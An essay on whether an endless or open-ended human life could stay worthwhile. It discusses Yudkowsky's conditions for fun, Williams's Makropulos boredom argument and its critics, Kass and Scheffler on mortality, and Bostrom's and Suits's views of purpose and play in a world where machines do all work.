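Minds have to be able to keep growing in ways that open up new ideas. Yudkowsky thinks that some insights are beyond any human brain, and that probably no mind, however large, could grasp everything. He takes Egan to believe that humans can already understand anything understandable. If Egan is right, a larger mind would only be faster, and would finish the available problems sooner. Minds also have to grow slowly enough for people to absorb what they have learned and remain recognisably themselves.

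The supply of problems has to grow faster than minds get through them. Yudkowsky notes that the number of problems a brain can represent grows exponentially with its size *N*, roughly as 2ᴺ. Far fewer are fun, because many teach the same lesson, but he thinks there would still be more fun than anyone could handle even if the number of fun problems grew only as *N*².

The answer depends on how quickly larger minds learn, and he gives no figure for that. Suppose the number of lessons available to a mind of size *N* grows as *N*² and its speed of learning grows as *N*. When the mind doubles in size, it has four times as many lessons and learns them twice as fast, so they last twice as long. If the speed of learning grows as *N*³ instead, the doubled mind learns eight times as fast, so the lessons last half as long, and after the next doubling they last a quarter as long. However often this mind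 doubled, it would run out of lessons in less than twice the time it took to finish the original stock.

The new lessons also have to be good ones. Yudkowsky considers whether deep insights might run out, leaving people to learn shallower ones and finally trivial facts, such as that 845 times 109 is 92,105. His best evidence against this comes from Turing machines, which are simple idealised computers. The busy beaver number for a given number of states is the most steps that any machine of that size takes before stopping, among those that do stop. He gives the numbers for one to four states as 1, 6, 21 and 107, and the number for five was then believed to be 47,176,870. No single program can calculate the whole series, so mathematics contains an endless supply of facts that cannot all be derived from any fixed summary.

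It doesn't follow that anyone would enjoy learning them, and Yudkowsky admits that studying slightly larger Turing machines forever might not be much of an adventure. One reader could not see why solving another irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than carving another table leg. The same reader suggested that people may one day copy insights directly between brains. A discovery would then be fresh only if nobody had made it before, and there would have to be enough discoveries for everyone. Another reader objected that insight and fun differ, since a champion sprinter has to learn relatively little. Yudkowsky claims to have dealt with only one ingredient of fun, and says his arguments are a reason for hope but not conclusive. They do show that we can infer little about the limits for larger minds from the fact that a human-sized mind gets bored with human-sized problems.

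### How fast life could keep improving

Yudkowsky thinks that each person's life should get better over time, partly because people get used to what they have. In *Continuous Improvement* he asks how long this could go on, which depends on whether each year has to add a percentage of the current level or only a fixed amount. The table compares growth of 1% a year with a fixed yearly gain worth 1% of the starting level. The last column gives the number of times the fixed gains would add up to another 1% rise.

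| Years | Level with 1% growth a year | Level with a fixed yearly gain | 1% rises under the fixed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 times the start | 2 times | about 70 |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 times | 11 times | about 240 |
| 10,000 | about 10⁴³ times | 101 times | about 460 |

A life that improved by 1% a year would be about 21,000 times as good after 1,000 years. It is hard to say what such a life would be like or how anyone would measure it, but the brain size it would require is easier to estimate. If enjoyment grows in proportion to brain size, a 1.4-kilogram brain would have to reach 29 tonnes. If enjoyment grows as the cube of brain size, 39 kilograms would be enough, but by year 10,000 the brain would still have to weigh hundreds of billions of tonnes.

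Yudkowsky calculates the maximum lifespan for 2% growth a year under the same cubic rule. The brain would need ten times as much matter every 350 years, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so he gets a limit of around 28,000 years. His calculation starts from a single atom, and starting instead from a human brain, which has about 10²⁶ atoms, cuts the limit to roughly 19,000 years. Even that is too high, because light would cross only part of the galaxy in that time, so the brain could not collect matter from the rest of the universe. Under known physics, steady percentage growth is therefore incompatible with living forever, however many good problems there are.

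Fixed gains require far fewer resources, and Yudkowsky says they could continue until the end of the universe in many versions of cosmology. But people might not notice them. Under Weber's law, a finding from the study of perception, people can detect a change only if it is at least a certain fraction of what is already there. If the smallest detectable improvement is 1%, the person in the table notices about 240 improvements in the first thousand years and only about 220 in the next nine thousand. Yudkowsky adds that people's brains may also need to grow by a percentage to hold larger and larger memories.

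An easier possibility is to improve only how life feels. A brain that recorded pleasure as a digital number could use 64 bits to represent levels up to 10³⁰⁸, enough for nearly 7,500 years of growth at 10% a year. But nobody knows whether a bigger number would produce more pleasure. One reader proposed turning the signal down slowly between steps, so that life could keep improving without ending up any better overall. Another said the idea seemed close to wireheading, or stimulating the brain's pleasure centre directly. That is a serious objection by Yudkowsky's own standards, because nothing in the person's life has improved except how it feels.

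A life worth continuing probably doesn't have to keep improving, either. In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, a reply to Yudkowsky's list, Alicorn (2012), another LessWrong writer, asks what is wrong with a life that stays at the same excellent level. If it became tedious, she says, it would not have stayed at that level. This seems right. Dinner can be as welcome tonight as it was a year ago without being any better, because hunger comes back. Yudkowsky's condition makes most sense as a remedy for pleasures that do fade.

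### Extra options and altered minds

A new option can make people worse off even if they can refuse it, though people often assume otherwise. Yudkowsky thinks the freedom to refuse reassures someone reading about a future more than it would help someone living in it. When alternatives differ in many ways, people tend to dwell on what they gave up, because losses hurt more than equal gains please. An easy way out can also spoil a challenge for someone who never takes it. A mountain may mean less to a climber if a helicopter is waiting at every ledge. People also predictably make certain kinds of mistakes, and a new option can give them another chance to make one.

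The worst case is a dangerous temptation that never goes away, such as a highly addictive drug or a completely realistic virtual world. Suppose one lapse is enough to trap you, and you resist on 99.99% of days. Your chance of getting through a century is still only about 3%. Yudkowsky does not want to ban every such option, but suggests making dangerous things difficult enough to get that anyone able to make one will understand what it could do to them. This protects better against ignorance than against weakness of will, since a chemist who can make an addictive drug may understand the danger and still become addicted.

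A designer could avoid many of these problems by changing people so that they were never tempted or bored. Yudkowsky advises changing the environment first, and then preferring small changes to minds over large ones. Altering a mind is harder and raises more ethical problems, and he warns that people who try to imagine doing it soon go beyond what they can imagine. Peer's case suggests another reason for restraint. If it is acceptable to make people love carving table legs, nearly any world can meet the conditions for a good life, so the conditions rule out almost nothing.

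Yudkowsky makes an exception for the largely inherited level of happiness that people tend to drift back to. If it stops any improvement in circumstances from lasting, he would delete it "without a qualm". One reader wanted to keep theirs, because a low level of happiness drove them to create things. *31 Laws of Fun* also proposes slightly shifting men's traits or women's desires so that the two match better. Alicorn thinks this outright contradicts the advice to start with the environment. That goes a little too far, since the advice allows small changes to minds as a later resort. But in three minutes she thought of several alternatives, including perfect birth control, complete privacy and better information about sex, which suggests that Yudkowsky skipped a step.

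### A day in such a life

Imagine a boatbuilder who is three hundred years old and lives in a coastal settlement of sixty people. In the morning she takes her newest boat out in a strong wind, with cold spray on her face and her full weight on the rope. The boat slides sideways in a cross-current, which none of her earlier boats did, and she can't explain it. She spends the afternoon testing small models in a tank with a neighbour, who blames the keel, and they argue about it until supper. In two weeks her cousin's family is due to sail the boat to an island where they want to live. If it isn't ready, they will have to wait a year for the next sailing season.

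She has a hard problem, a new idea to learn, physical work, a skill of her own, a friend to argue with and a result that matters. Now suppose she could look up the explanation for the cross-current in the settlement's archive in a minute. Yudkowsky's condition about doing things oneself is a reason not to. So is his remark that telling people truths they have not yet worked out does not always help them. But her cousin's family may lose a year if she takes too long, so by the reasoning of the cancer example she should look up the answer.

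Doing things oneself conflicts with doing things that have consequences. The more her work matters to other people, the harder it is to justify doing it slowly for her own enjoyment. Lower stakes would help, because she could reasonably ask the family to let her work it out if they would lose only an afternoon. The lost hours in EverQuest show that a modest penalty can still hold people's attention. Removing the archive would also give her the problem to solve again, but then someone would have made the family wait a year to keep her life interesting.

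### Whether the conditions are only one person's taste

Alicorn's main objection is that if people in the future cannot have something they want because somebody once wrote a law of fun against it, they will know whom to blame. She accepts that a good future might be frightening at first, but thinks it would be sad if it were disappointing. She also doubts that any list could suit everyone, saying she has "never yet sincerely overestimated human heterogeneity".

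Most of her examples are things Yudkowsky likes and she doesn't. She wants to play the flute now, and may not be interested in whittling one until the seventeenth century of her life. She would rather cook in a pot someone else made than eat insects for fifty years while she learns to fire clay. She points out that people in the ancestral environment also ate food that others had gathered and listened to music that others played, so the list leaves out what people can do for one another. Her only response to Yudkowsky's proposal that the future should hold pleasant surprises, with details people don't know in advance, is a long scream.

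The readers' discussion of surprises gives her some support. Yudkowsky described a world where everyone knows what abilities come with age and another where older people refuse to say, and he felt the second was more alive. One reader chose the first, saying life already has enough surprises without artificial ones. Another was astonished that anybody would prefer the second even slightly. A few comments can't show how common either preference is, but these show that not everyone shares Yudkowsky's.

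Some of her criticisms are mistaken. Robert Miles, another reader, pointed out that Yudkowsky had asked for a world more like the savanna than a windowless office is, which a pleasant park or a well-designed house could satisfy. Vladimir Nesov replied that the posts were meant to train people to notice what is wrong with a proposed utopia, not to give an artificial intelligence rules to enforce. He took one of their lessons to be that writing such rules by hand is a bad idea. This answers the charge that Yudkowsky would force everyone to whittle, but it does not show that Yudkowsky has correctly identified what makes a proposed future bad for people unlike him.

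Alicorn complains that some of the conditions on Yudkowsky's list are wrong for her. He says the list is incomplete, but adding good things he forgot, such as humour, wouldn't fix the conditions already there. It would be better to treat the conditions as things that should be available, so that anyone who wants to whittle flutes can do it and everyone else can simply play them.

Even that would not suit everyone at once. Alicorn says she can tolerate not knowing how a story ends as long as she is free to look it up. For someone who needs the suspense to be real, the same freedom is one of Yudkowsky's harmful options, an easy way out that spoils the challenge even if they never use it. Will Sawin, a reader, suggested that the rules of such a world could differ from person to person without each person choosing their own. The archive could then be locked for the boatbuilder and open to her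 cousin. But the boatbuilder could still ask her cousin what was in it, and Yudkowsky had hoped to rely on stable rules that were the same for everyone.

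## The argument that an endless life must become boring

A life could meet all of Yudkowsky's conditions for three hundred years and still become boring later. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that any endless life would. He took the title and main character from a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos was 42 when her father gave her an elixir of life. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Would immortality be desirable* (2012) explains that the elixir kept her at that biological age for another 300 years, after which she could take it again or let herself die. By the time of the play she is cold, bored and indifferent to everything, and she refuses a second dose.

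Williams thought most people have good reason to avoid death because they have categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive. Other desires depend on being alive already. A woman with toothache wants to see a dentist if she is going to be around next week, but she doesn't stay alive in order to see one. Wanting to finish a novel or watch her son grow up does give her a reason to stay alive. On this view, death is bad when it comes before a person's categorical desires run out. Elina had outlived hers, and Williams thought anyone else would too, given enough time.

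He argued for this with a dilemma about Elina's character, meaning her settled interests, tastes and commitments. If her character stays fixed, only a limited number of things can happen that would mean anything to her, and after three centuries they have all happened. She can still meet strangers, but they remind her of people she already knew. If her character instead changes, so that she finds new interests whenever the old ones fail, it is unclear why she should regard the later person's life as a continuation of her own.

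Williams set two conditions for a future that someone could hope for as her own survival. The person living it must be her, and that person's life must make sense in light of the aims she has now. The second condition matters because someone can remain the same person, in the same body, through any number of changes. If Elina were going to become a contented beekeeper with no interest in music, she might agree that the beekeeper would be her and still see nothing to look forward to.

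Williams asked for something that would make boredom "unthinkable" in an endless life. Burley (2009) reports the American philosopher John Martin Fischer's complaint that this is too strict, since nobody says an ordinary life is worthwhile only if boredom in it is unthinkable. The complaint is fair if Williams means occasional boredom, but less so if he means permanent boredom, because even a small risk of that adds up over time. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 each century, the chance of avoiding it for a million years is about 1 in 22,000. Someone who will live forever therefore has reason to ask for more protection against it than someone who will live eighty years.

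### Pleasures that come back

Fischer's reply, first published in 1994, distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. Someone afraid of heights might climb a mountain once to prove that she can, and then have no reason of that kind to climb it again. The pleasure of a good meal or a favourite piece of music is repeatable because the appetite for it returns. Against Professional Philosophy (2020), a blog that summarises his argument, adds that repeatable pleasures need to be suitably spaced. Nobody wants the same dinner six times in one day, but an immortal would have plenty of time to leave gaps.

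Spacing out repeated pleasures works in ordinary lives, and experiments can test how well, but nobody can test it over ten thousand years. Better spacing also wouldn't make the desire for a good dinner categorical, because most people want one on the assumption that they will be alive to eat it. Elina might enjoy her soup every evening and still have no reason to want another century. A hedonist would disagree, because hedonists count enough enjoyment as a reason to go on. Matthew Jernberg, who presents a podcast on the philosophy of death, argues that repetition cannot exhaust anything valuable in itself. That may be true of the value, but even if a song is as beautiful on the millionth hearing as on the first, the listener may have stopped caring.

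Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, also distinguish self-focused desires, such as wanting to eat a warm cookie with ice cream, from other-focused desires, such as wanting your child to enjoy one. Other-focused desires are better candidates for categorical desires, because a parent often has a reason to be around next year even if nothing new will happen to the parent. New ones also arise as long as there are people who need things. These desires are a reason to doubt that boredom is inevitable, but they don't guarantee that we would avoid it, because affection can fade too.

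Some desires may have no natural end. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works, and says people have made similar claims for love, friendship and self-improvement. The scientist seems to escape the dilemma because she can keep the same character by staying curious and keep her life varied by studying new things, from stars to beetles. Williams had already considered a person absorbed in intellectual enquiry. He answered that enquiry satisfies people who could be doing something else, and that we should not assume it would satisfy someone who could never do anything else. But the scientist can do other things too, such as spend time with friends. It is harder to say whether she would run out of questions, and that depends partly on whether her mind can grow.

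Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, object that Williams treats two kinds of boredom as one. Situational boredom is a response to particular circumstances, as when a passenger on a delayed train is bored until it moves. Habitual boredom stays with a person whatever she is doing, and this is the kind Elina has. Repetition easily explains why someone would tire of one opera, but not why she would tire of everything. Bortolotti and Nagasawa conclude that Williams gives no persuasive argument that an immortal life must be boring.

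They are right that he needs a further step. But psychologists have studied chronic boredom in people who have lived for a few decades and have plenty left to try. Such a person is mistaken if she thinks nothing could interest her, while an immortal who had used up everything she could care about would be correct. We can therefore learn little about the immortal from studies of people with ordinary lifespans.

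### Changing slowly and forgetting

People already change a great deal without seeming to lose themselves. A six-year-old girl who cares mostly about dinosaurs may care mostly about her patients at forty, and nobody thinks she would have been better off dying at seven. For similar reasons, Jernberg thinks any requirement that a future self resemble the present one is too conservative.

Ferrero (2015), in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, explains how this could continue without end. People try to make their plans, promises and responsibilities fit together over a stretch of life, but not usually over the whole of it. They outgrow old commitments and expect to outgrow some present ones. Ferrero pictures this stretch as a horizon that moves with the person. A woman may have no idea what she will care about in five hundred years, but she gets there gradually and understands her life at every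 point along the way.

Suppose she replaces a tenth of her categorical desires every ten years. After a century she still has about 35% of those she began with, and after five hundred years about half of one percent. At every point she shares most of her aims with the person she will be ten years later, so she always has a good reason to live another decade. But at the beginning, her desires give her very little reason to want the five-hundredth year. Ferrero's reply therefore works for someone deciding whether to continue, but less well for someone deciding now whether to live for ever. He also grants that even gradual change might eventually threaten a person's survival, and he leaves open whether the good things in life would run out.

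The world can also change and take away what a person cares about while she stays the same. Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, thinks this is a more pressing threat than repetition. He recommends looking at what people value instead of what they desire. A poet might value writing in her own language and never tire of it, but after a thousand years perhaps nobody else would speak it. If her readers were also immortal, they could keep speaking it, so part of the danger comes from outliving other people.

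Forgetting is another way to keep old interests fresh. 1000-Word Philosophy calls this "recycling" categorical desires, because someone who has forgotten satisfying a desire might come to have it again. People already do this on a small scale when they reread a detective story after forgetting who did it. Forgetting a plot is harmless, but the loss grows with the importance of what is forgotten. A woman who had to forget her marriage to fall in love with her husband again would lose something she wanted to keep. If she had to forget nearly everything every century, she would be living a series of short lives in one body, and her earlier self would have the same trouble looking forward to the later lives as Elina has with the beekeeper.

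### What a finite mind can hold

A mind that lives for ever without growing must eventually forget. If it stores *n* bits of information, each a 0 or a 1, it has at most 2ⁿ possible states. With 10 bits there are 1,024, so a mind that changed state once a second would have to return to an earlier state within about 17 minutes. If nothing from outside affected it and its present state determined the next one, it would then repeat the same sequence of states for ever.

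News from outside could keep the mind out of a fixed loop, but it could not prevent repetition. A century in the life of this mind is a finite series of states, so only finitely many different centuries are possible. An endless life contains infinitely many centuries, so at least one of them must recur infinitely often, the same in every detail as far as the mind can tell.

A human brain stores far more than 300 bits, but even 300 bits, roughly enough to store a phrase of forty letters, allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. A mind of that size could change state a billion times a second for around 6 × 10⁷³ years before it had to repeat one.

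Exact repetition would not be boring. Someone gets bored with a song because she remembers hearing it, and her memories are part of her mind's state. If her whole mind returned to the state it was in when she first heard the song, the song would sound new. The finite-mind argument therefore doesn't support Williams's prediction, but it does show that a mind that never grows can have only a limited amount of new experience. That limit matters to anyone who thinks an exact repeat adds nothing to a life.

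A mind needs to grow very little to avoid exact repetition. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible states, so the mind could keep ahead by adding one bit whenever its age doubled. Keeping memories takes much more growth. A mind that permanently stored even one new bit about each year would need memory proportional to its age. Avoiding repetition also isn't enough to make a life interesting, since a counter that adds one every year never repeats a number either. The hope that an endless life could stay interesting still depends on Yudkowsky's claim that growing minds find good problems faster than they use them up.

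### Endless lives and open-ended lives

Elina's life was never endless in the strict sense, since she could stop taking the elixir. New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death* (2019) imagines an elixir whose effects nobody can reverse, and also rules out suicide. An endless life in this sense continues whether or not the person wants it to, while an open-ended life lasts as long as the person likes. An essay from IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, adds that people living open-ended lives might still be vulnerable to accidents and violence. According to the essay, most supporters of life extension want a life that could end, while traditional ideas of heaven and hell often seem to involve one that could not.

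In *Life Is Good*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, Fischer describes a choice proposed by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. Every Monday you choose either another week of life, in good health and good circumstances, or a painless death. Nagel said he would choose the week. Fischer says he would too, every time, and that this amounts to choosing to live for ever.

Choosing one more week at a time is not equivalent to choosing to live forever, because each choice commits Fischer to only a week. To know that he would also choose the ten-millionth week, he would have to know what he will be like almost 200,000 years from now, and Williams disputes that he can know this. If Fischer is wrong and a week turns out to be dull, he can stop at the end of it, but someone who had taken the irreversible elixir could not. Mikel Burley argues in *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) that neither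 side has firm grounds for its claims. He is surely right about the ten-millionth week, but a person doesn't need firm grounds to choose the next week.

Many of the replies to Williams succeed only for open-ended lives. Slow change gives people a reason to want the next decade, and repeatable pleasures are worth having for as long as they repeat. A. G. Gorman defends a version of Williams's argument against the charge of a double standard. Gorman concludes that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy immortality, but no one has good reason to bet on being such a person. That advice is persuasive for an elixir whose effects cannot be reversed. The bet carries little risk in an open-ended life, because anyone who turns out not to enjoy that life can choose to end it.

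The option to leave is risky because someone might choose to die during a period of boredom that would have passed. Elina might have recovered her interest in life a year after refusing the second dose. Others might stay on unhappily because they were afraid to die. A long waiting period would give people like Elina some protection, but it would also delay some people who really had finished. Still, an open-ended life makes Williams's prediction much less alarming. If he is right, people will eventually want to stop, but that could be after eighty years or eighty thousand.

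### Whether values need a deadline

Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, objects to endless life for a different reason, which would hold even if nobody ever got bored. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he argues that human values depend on life being finite, and he gives three reasons. People understand success in relation to the stages of life, so learning to read is an achievement for a child but not for an adult. Ideas such as danger, loss and safety get much of their meaning from the fact that people can die. And people have to decide what is worth doing because they don't have time to do everything.

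In an interview with Marshall, *Death, afterlife, justice and value*, Scheffler said that people who wish to live for ever usually want some version of their present lives to continue. He thinks the wish is confused, because the knowledge of death has shaped nearly everything in those lives, including what people care about. In the abstract of his paper *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, he defends the fear of dying as reasonable, but argues that people need to die to keep their confidence in the value of what they do.

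The reason about stages is the weakest of the three. IEET's essay points out that an immortal life could also divide into stages of limited length, and a person could be a beginner at the violin at the age of nine hundred. Ferrero answers the other two. Pain and a friend's betrayal would still hurt someone who never died. Immortals can also face hard choices, because opportunities can be scarce even when time is not. A mother who spends a year at sea may miss her son's first steps, and she will never get another chance to see them even if she lives for ever.

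Ferrero counts opportunities as scarce if a choice rules out even one irreplaceable thing, however worthless, such as the chance to pick up a particular pebble. Scarcity that slight cannot fill the role Scheffler gives death. For that, immortals would need to face serious losses fairly often, as people do now when one choice closes off others and the effects build up over time. Ferrero's answer therefore works well for immortals in a world like the present one, but less well if they could rebuild or rerun whatever they had missed.

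Scheffler also says that we have little or no idea what, if anything, would matter to immortal beings. If so, we can't be confident that nothing would. The Swedish philosopher Martin Hägglund goes further, claiming that an endless life would have no purpose. Love of All Wisdom's *Would eternal life be meaningless* (2021) replies that he has overlooked the pleasures of eating and drinking, which don't depend on a deadline. Hägglund adds that someone who could never die could never give up her life for something she cared about more. This is true of an endless life, but a person with an open-ended life could still make that sacrifice, and would have more life to give up.

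### Kass's case against longer life

Leon Kass, an American physician and bioethicist, objects to open-ended lives too, and even to modest extensions. In *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, a First Things essay adapted from a lecture he gave in 2000, he asks whether another twenty years would add much to the pleasures of life. He doubts that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more games, or that many parents would want ten more years of raising children. He also thinks that a limit on life makes people take it seriously, and that beauty and love depend on knowing that things will not last. In his view, immortals could not be noble, because they could not risk their lives for anything.

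The first point assumes that people would fill the extra years with more of the same, but the tennis player could take up something else. Kass also predicts that if people stayed healthy, death would always seem untimely and they would keep trying to postpone it. This is a difficulty for him, because if healthy people of 120 still wanted to live, that would suggest they had not lost interest. He notices the tension and says his prediction holds unless a longer life turned out to be less satisfying, but he offers no evidence that it would.

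Kass allows that the desire to understand things may not need death as a spur and that the best friendships seem able to grow indefinitely, but he suspects these exceptions are rare. Yet learning and other people are central to the life Yudkowsky describes, and how rare they are as reasons to live is an empirical question. The other benefits Kass attributes to mortality depend more on loss than on one's own death. A flower withers whether or not the person looking at it will, and someone who spends ten years in prison to protect a friend has done something noble even if she will live forever. *Living Forever as Leon Kass*, in Bioethics Today, objects more broadly that Kass never explains why being human for longer should make anyone less human.

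Kass's most serious worry concerns children. He thinks experience wears people down, however healthy they are, until little surprises them and injustice no longer makes them angry. The young bring back hope and boldness, and he thinks the old have to make way for them. He goes too far when he calls the wish for a longer life hostile to children, because grandparents often want to live longer to see their grandchildren grow up. He had also promised to show that death is good for the person who dies, but making way for others mainly benefits those others. Still, children are a reason to worry about everybody having an open-ended life. In a settlement of sixty people where nobody ever chose to leave, there would be no room for a child unless the settlement grew.

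## Purpose in a world where nothing needs doing

People with open-ended lives would still have to find something to do, and people now do most things because they have to. They work to pay the rent, cook to feed their families and brush their teeth to prevent decay. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what would be left if machines took over all of this. He calls the result a post-instrumental world, where human effort has no practical purpose. He also assumes that people could alter their own moods, abilities and desires at will. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview about the book, he compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape. He wonders whether people without those necessities would become contented blobs of pleasure.

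Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and regards it as the smaller part of the problem. His answer to it is a leisure culture that would teach people to enjoy the arts, sport, nature and conversation. Hammerton (2024), in a review that shares the title of Bostrom's book, *Deep Utopia*, finds this answer persuasive. Greed would not bring the jobs back, because people could not earn more by working if machines did all work better and more cheaply. Two billionaires who each want the world's largest yacht can never both be satisfied, but neither could get a bigger one by taking a job.

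"Deep redundancy" is worse because leisure has practical reasons in it too.

### The reasons for a morning run

Take a woman who runs five kilometres before breakfast. She has several reasons, and technology could deal with them one at a time.

1. Running keeps her fit. Bostrom imagines microscopic robots that condition the body during sleep, so she would be just as fit if she stayed in bed.
2. It puts her in a good mood. If she can adjust her brain directly, she can have the same mood without the run.
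3. She thinks that getting up in the cold has made her more determined. Bostrom also considers brain editing that adds knowledge and skills without study, and the same method might add determination.
4. She runs with a neighbour, and they talk. They could talk over tea, or each could talk to an artificial companion that listens better.

She may still like the feeling of running. She may want to finish the course in under 25 minutes on her own legs, and her neighbour may want to run with her in particular. No machine can give her these things in place of the run. But they may not be enough to get her out of bed on a wet morning, when she now goes partly because skipping runs would leave her worse off. Shopping also loses its practical purpose once a machine is better than she is at choosing things she likes, though she might still enjoy browsing.

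Raising children is a harder case than that of the runner who refuses the robots, because the runner harms nobody else. In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis describes Bostrom's example of an artificial nanny who is "flawed in all the right ways". If a child is better off with the nanny, parents who insist on doing the job themselves always do the child some harm.

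This assumes that the nanny can provide everything that is good for the daughter. If she also needs her father's attention, he can still give her something the nanny can't, even if the nanny is better at treating a fever. He would have less to do than parents have now, though. Parenting also could not take up enough of a very long life to give it a purpose, as the writer Calum Chace notes in his review. Eighteen years is less than 2% of a thousand-year life.

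### What Bostrom thinks would be left

Bostrom starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly because they picture a drug addict on a dirty mattress. He thinks they might change their minds if they could sample the pleasures that advanced technology would offer. In his view, pleasure may even be the most important thing in utopia, though not the only important one.

Bostrom next adds what he calls experience texture, the content that comes with the pleasure. Someone could take pleasure in contemplating beauty, understanding a truth or admiring goodness, as in some traditional ideas of heaven. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of people who acquire a great literary critic's refinement, then go on to art as far beyond Shakespeare as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. Bostrom thinks a solved world could certainly have both pleasure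 and rich experience.

Bostrom is less sure about interestingness. Chace points out that people who can edit their minds can stop feeling bored, but this doesn't make their lives any less boring. Peer, Egan's carver of table legs, is delighted with a life that is still extremely boring. Bostrom suggests that as people use up the art worth appreciating, they could adjust their standards to notice finer distinctions. This answer is weak, because Peer could do the same with the grain of each table leg. A better answer is that repeatable pleasures, as Fischer calls them, never had to be interesting. Bostrom's example is the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on a 200th birthday. He also compares an unchanging utopia to a kaleidoscope, which keeps making new patterns from fixed rules. Scale matters too, according to *New Book Summary*, a reader's digest of the book. Hardly anyone can make the universe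 more interesting, but that need not bother someone who can make life more interesting for her friends.

Experience alone would leave people with nothing to do, so Bostrom adds artificial purpose. For example, a golfer decides to get a ball into 18 holes using only a club. Carrying the ball to each hole would not achieve her goal, because using only a club is part of the goal. People in utopia could likewise set themselves goals that rule out asking a machine to achieve them.

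Some purposes might also come from other people. Suppose Ann wants Ben to have what he wants, and Ben wants Ann to do something herself. Ann then has a real purpose that no machine can fulfil for her. Bostrom admits that the example is "a bit hokey", but he thinks subtler versions are common. The Independent mentions a gift made by hand to express a feeling for someone. A friend who asks you to speak at his wedding may be disappointed if a machine wrote the speech, however good it is. Traditions can work this way too, because a community that built robots to perform its rituals would not have kept the traditions up. So can commitments to the dead, since only a grandmother's descendants can fulfil her wish that they remember her.

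Bostrom suspects that there are many more of these "quiet values", which people overlook now because pain and injustice are so urgent, much as daylight hides the stars. Reasons such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape could count for more in a solved world.

He therefore expects pleasure, rich experience and artificial purpose to survive, along with some natural purposes that depend mostly on other people and shared traditions. He doubts that people would still be needed for practical things, and says they may have to give up or rethink some of their values. He is still optimistic about the life that would result.

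### Suits and the utopia of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits had already given a bolder answer in *The Grasshopper* (Suits, 2005), a dialogue first published in 1978 in which the idle insect of Aesop's fable defends play. The Grasshopper imagines a world where machines will build you a house if you just think of one (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018). Nobody there has to do anything as a means to something else. The Grasshopper concludes that people would play games, and that game playing is the ideal of human existence.

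Ludwig Wittgenstein had claimed that games have no feature in common that could define them. Suits disagreed and gave a definition, which *Homo Ludens*, an article on the book, sets out in four parts:

- The prelusory goal is a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole.
- The lusory means are the ways of reaching it that the rules permit.
- The constitutive rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones.
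- The lusory attitude is the player's acceptance of the rules just because they make the activity possible.

Suits shortened this to "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2026), he says that adding unnecessary obstacles would be irrational anywhere except in a game.

By this definition, the woman who runs for her health is not playing a game, because she would gladly take a pill that worked as well. If she races her neighbour to the bridge, she is playing one, and she won't accept a lift. Technology can give her health without the running, but taking away the running would also take away the race. Games would therefore survive in a world where machines could do everything.

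Suits argues more convincingly that striving would become game-playing than that games would fill the whole of life. Even if all striving took the form of games, people could still do things that involve no obstacle, such as listening to a quartet with a friend or drinking tea. Bostrom's list has room for both.

### Whether chosen obstacles are enough

Astral Codex Ten raises a doubt about sport. Suppose scientists know the perfect training programme for everyone, and a computer can predict from your genes exactly how much you will lift after two years. Competitors would then differ only in how faithfully they follow the programme, and one might lose the title because he missed a session to attend his mother's funeral. Team games would still involve some chance, since no model can predict every gust of wind. But if people have artificial bodies, the richest player may buy the best one, and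 players would end up arguing about what counts as an unfair advantage.

The best reply is that a game needs an obstacle, which can exist even when the result is certain. Most people who enter a marathon know they won't win, and a runner with an accurate forecast of her time still has to run the distance. A game also isn't spoiled when machines play it better, since people still play chess decades after computers overtook the best human players. Perfect prediction would hurt spectators and champions more, because suspense is much of the point for them.

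It is harder for chosen obstacles to provide danger. Alexander notes that a helicopter can already take people up Everest, and climbers don't feel that this makes the climb pointless. But a climber isn't risking her life if machines would instantly rescue her from any fall. Bostrom mentions in passing that there could be zones without such help, where people who die stay dead. Alexander likes this idea best, but asks what should happen if someone lying in a crevasse regrets her choice and shouts for help. Giving her a safe word would allow a rescue, but it would also remove the danger she went there for.

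Even in such a zone, she faces the danger only because she wanted some. A mountain rescuer who climbs through a storm to reach an injured man has a reason to go whether or not she likes climbing. Chosen obstacles can take just as much skill and courage, but they can't give her that kind of reason. Amateur musicians show that people can care deeply about difficult things that nobody needs them to do. But nearly all of these musicians are needed elsewhere, by a child or an employer, so they are weaker evidence about a life made up only of such things.

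### Meaning without being useful

Some philosophers think a life needs more than absorbing activities to be meaningful. On Thaddeus Metz's theory, as Hammerton explains it, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. People in a solved world fail this test if a machine would have produced at least as much value without them. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good, which they could do better than anyone can now. On his own theory, meaning comes from a purpose that takes up much of a person's life and reaches beyond its everyday concerns, but doesn't have to produce anything.

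Hammerton objects that Bostrom shows only that one plausible theory allows meaningful lives in utopia, without defending that theory against its rivals. He also complains that Bostrom never says how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure and beauty. If pleasure and meaning should be multiplied together, like the factors in Moorhouse and MacAskill's model, a life with almost no meaning is worth very little, however pleasant it is.

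Bostrom could answer that nobody needs exact weights to compare utopia with the present, because getting rid of disease, poverty and other miseries might be reason enough to want it. That is a good answer for the comparison with the present, but it doesn't help anyone choose between a world that automates everything and one that has cured all diseases and still leaves people some useful work.

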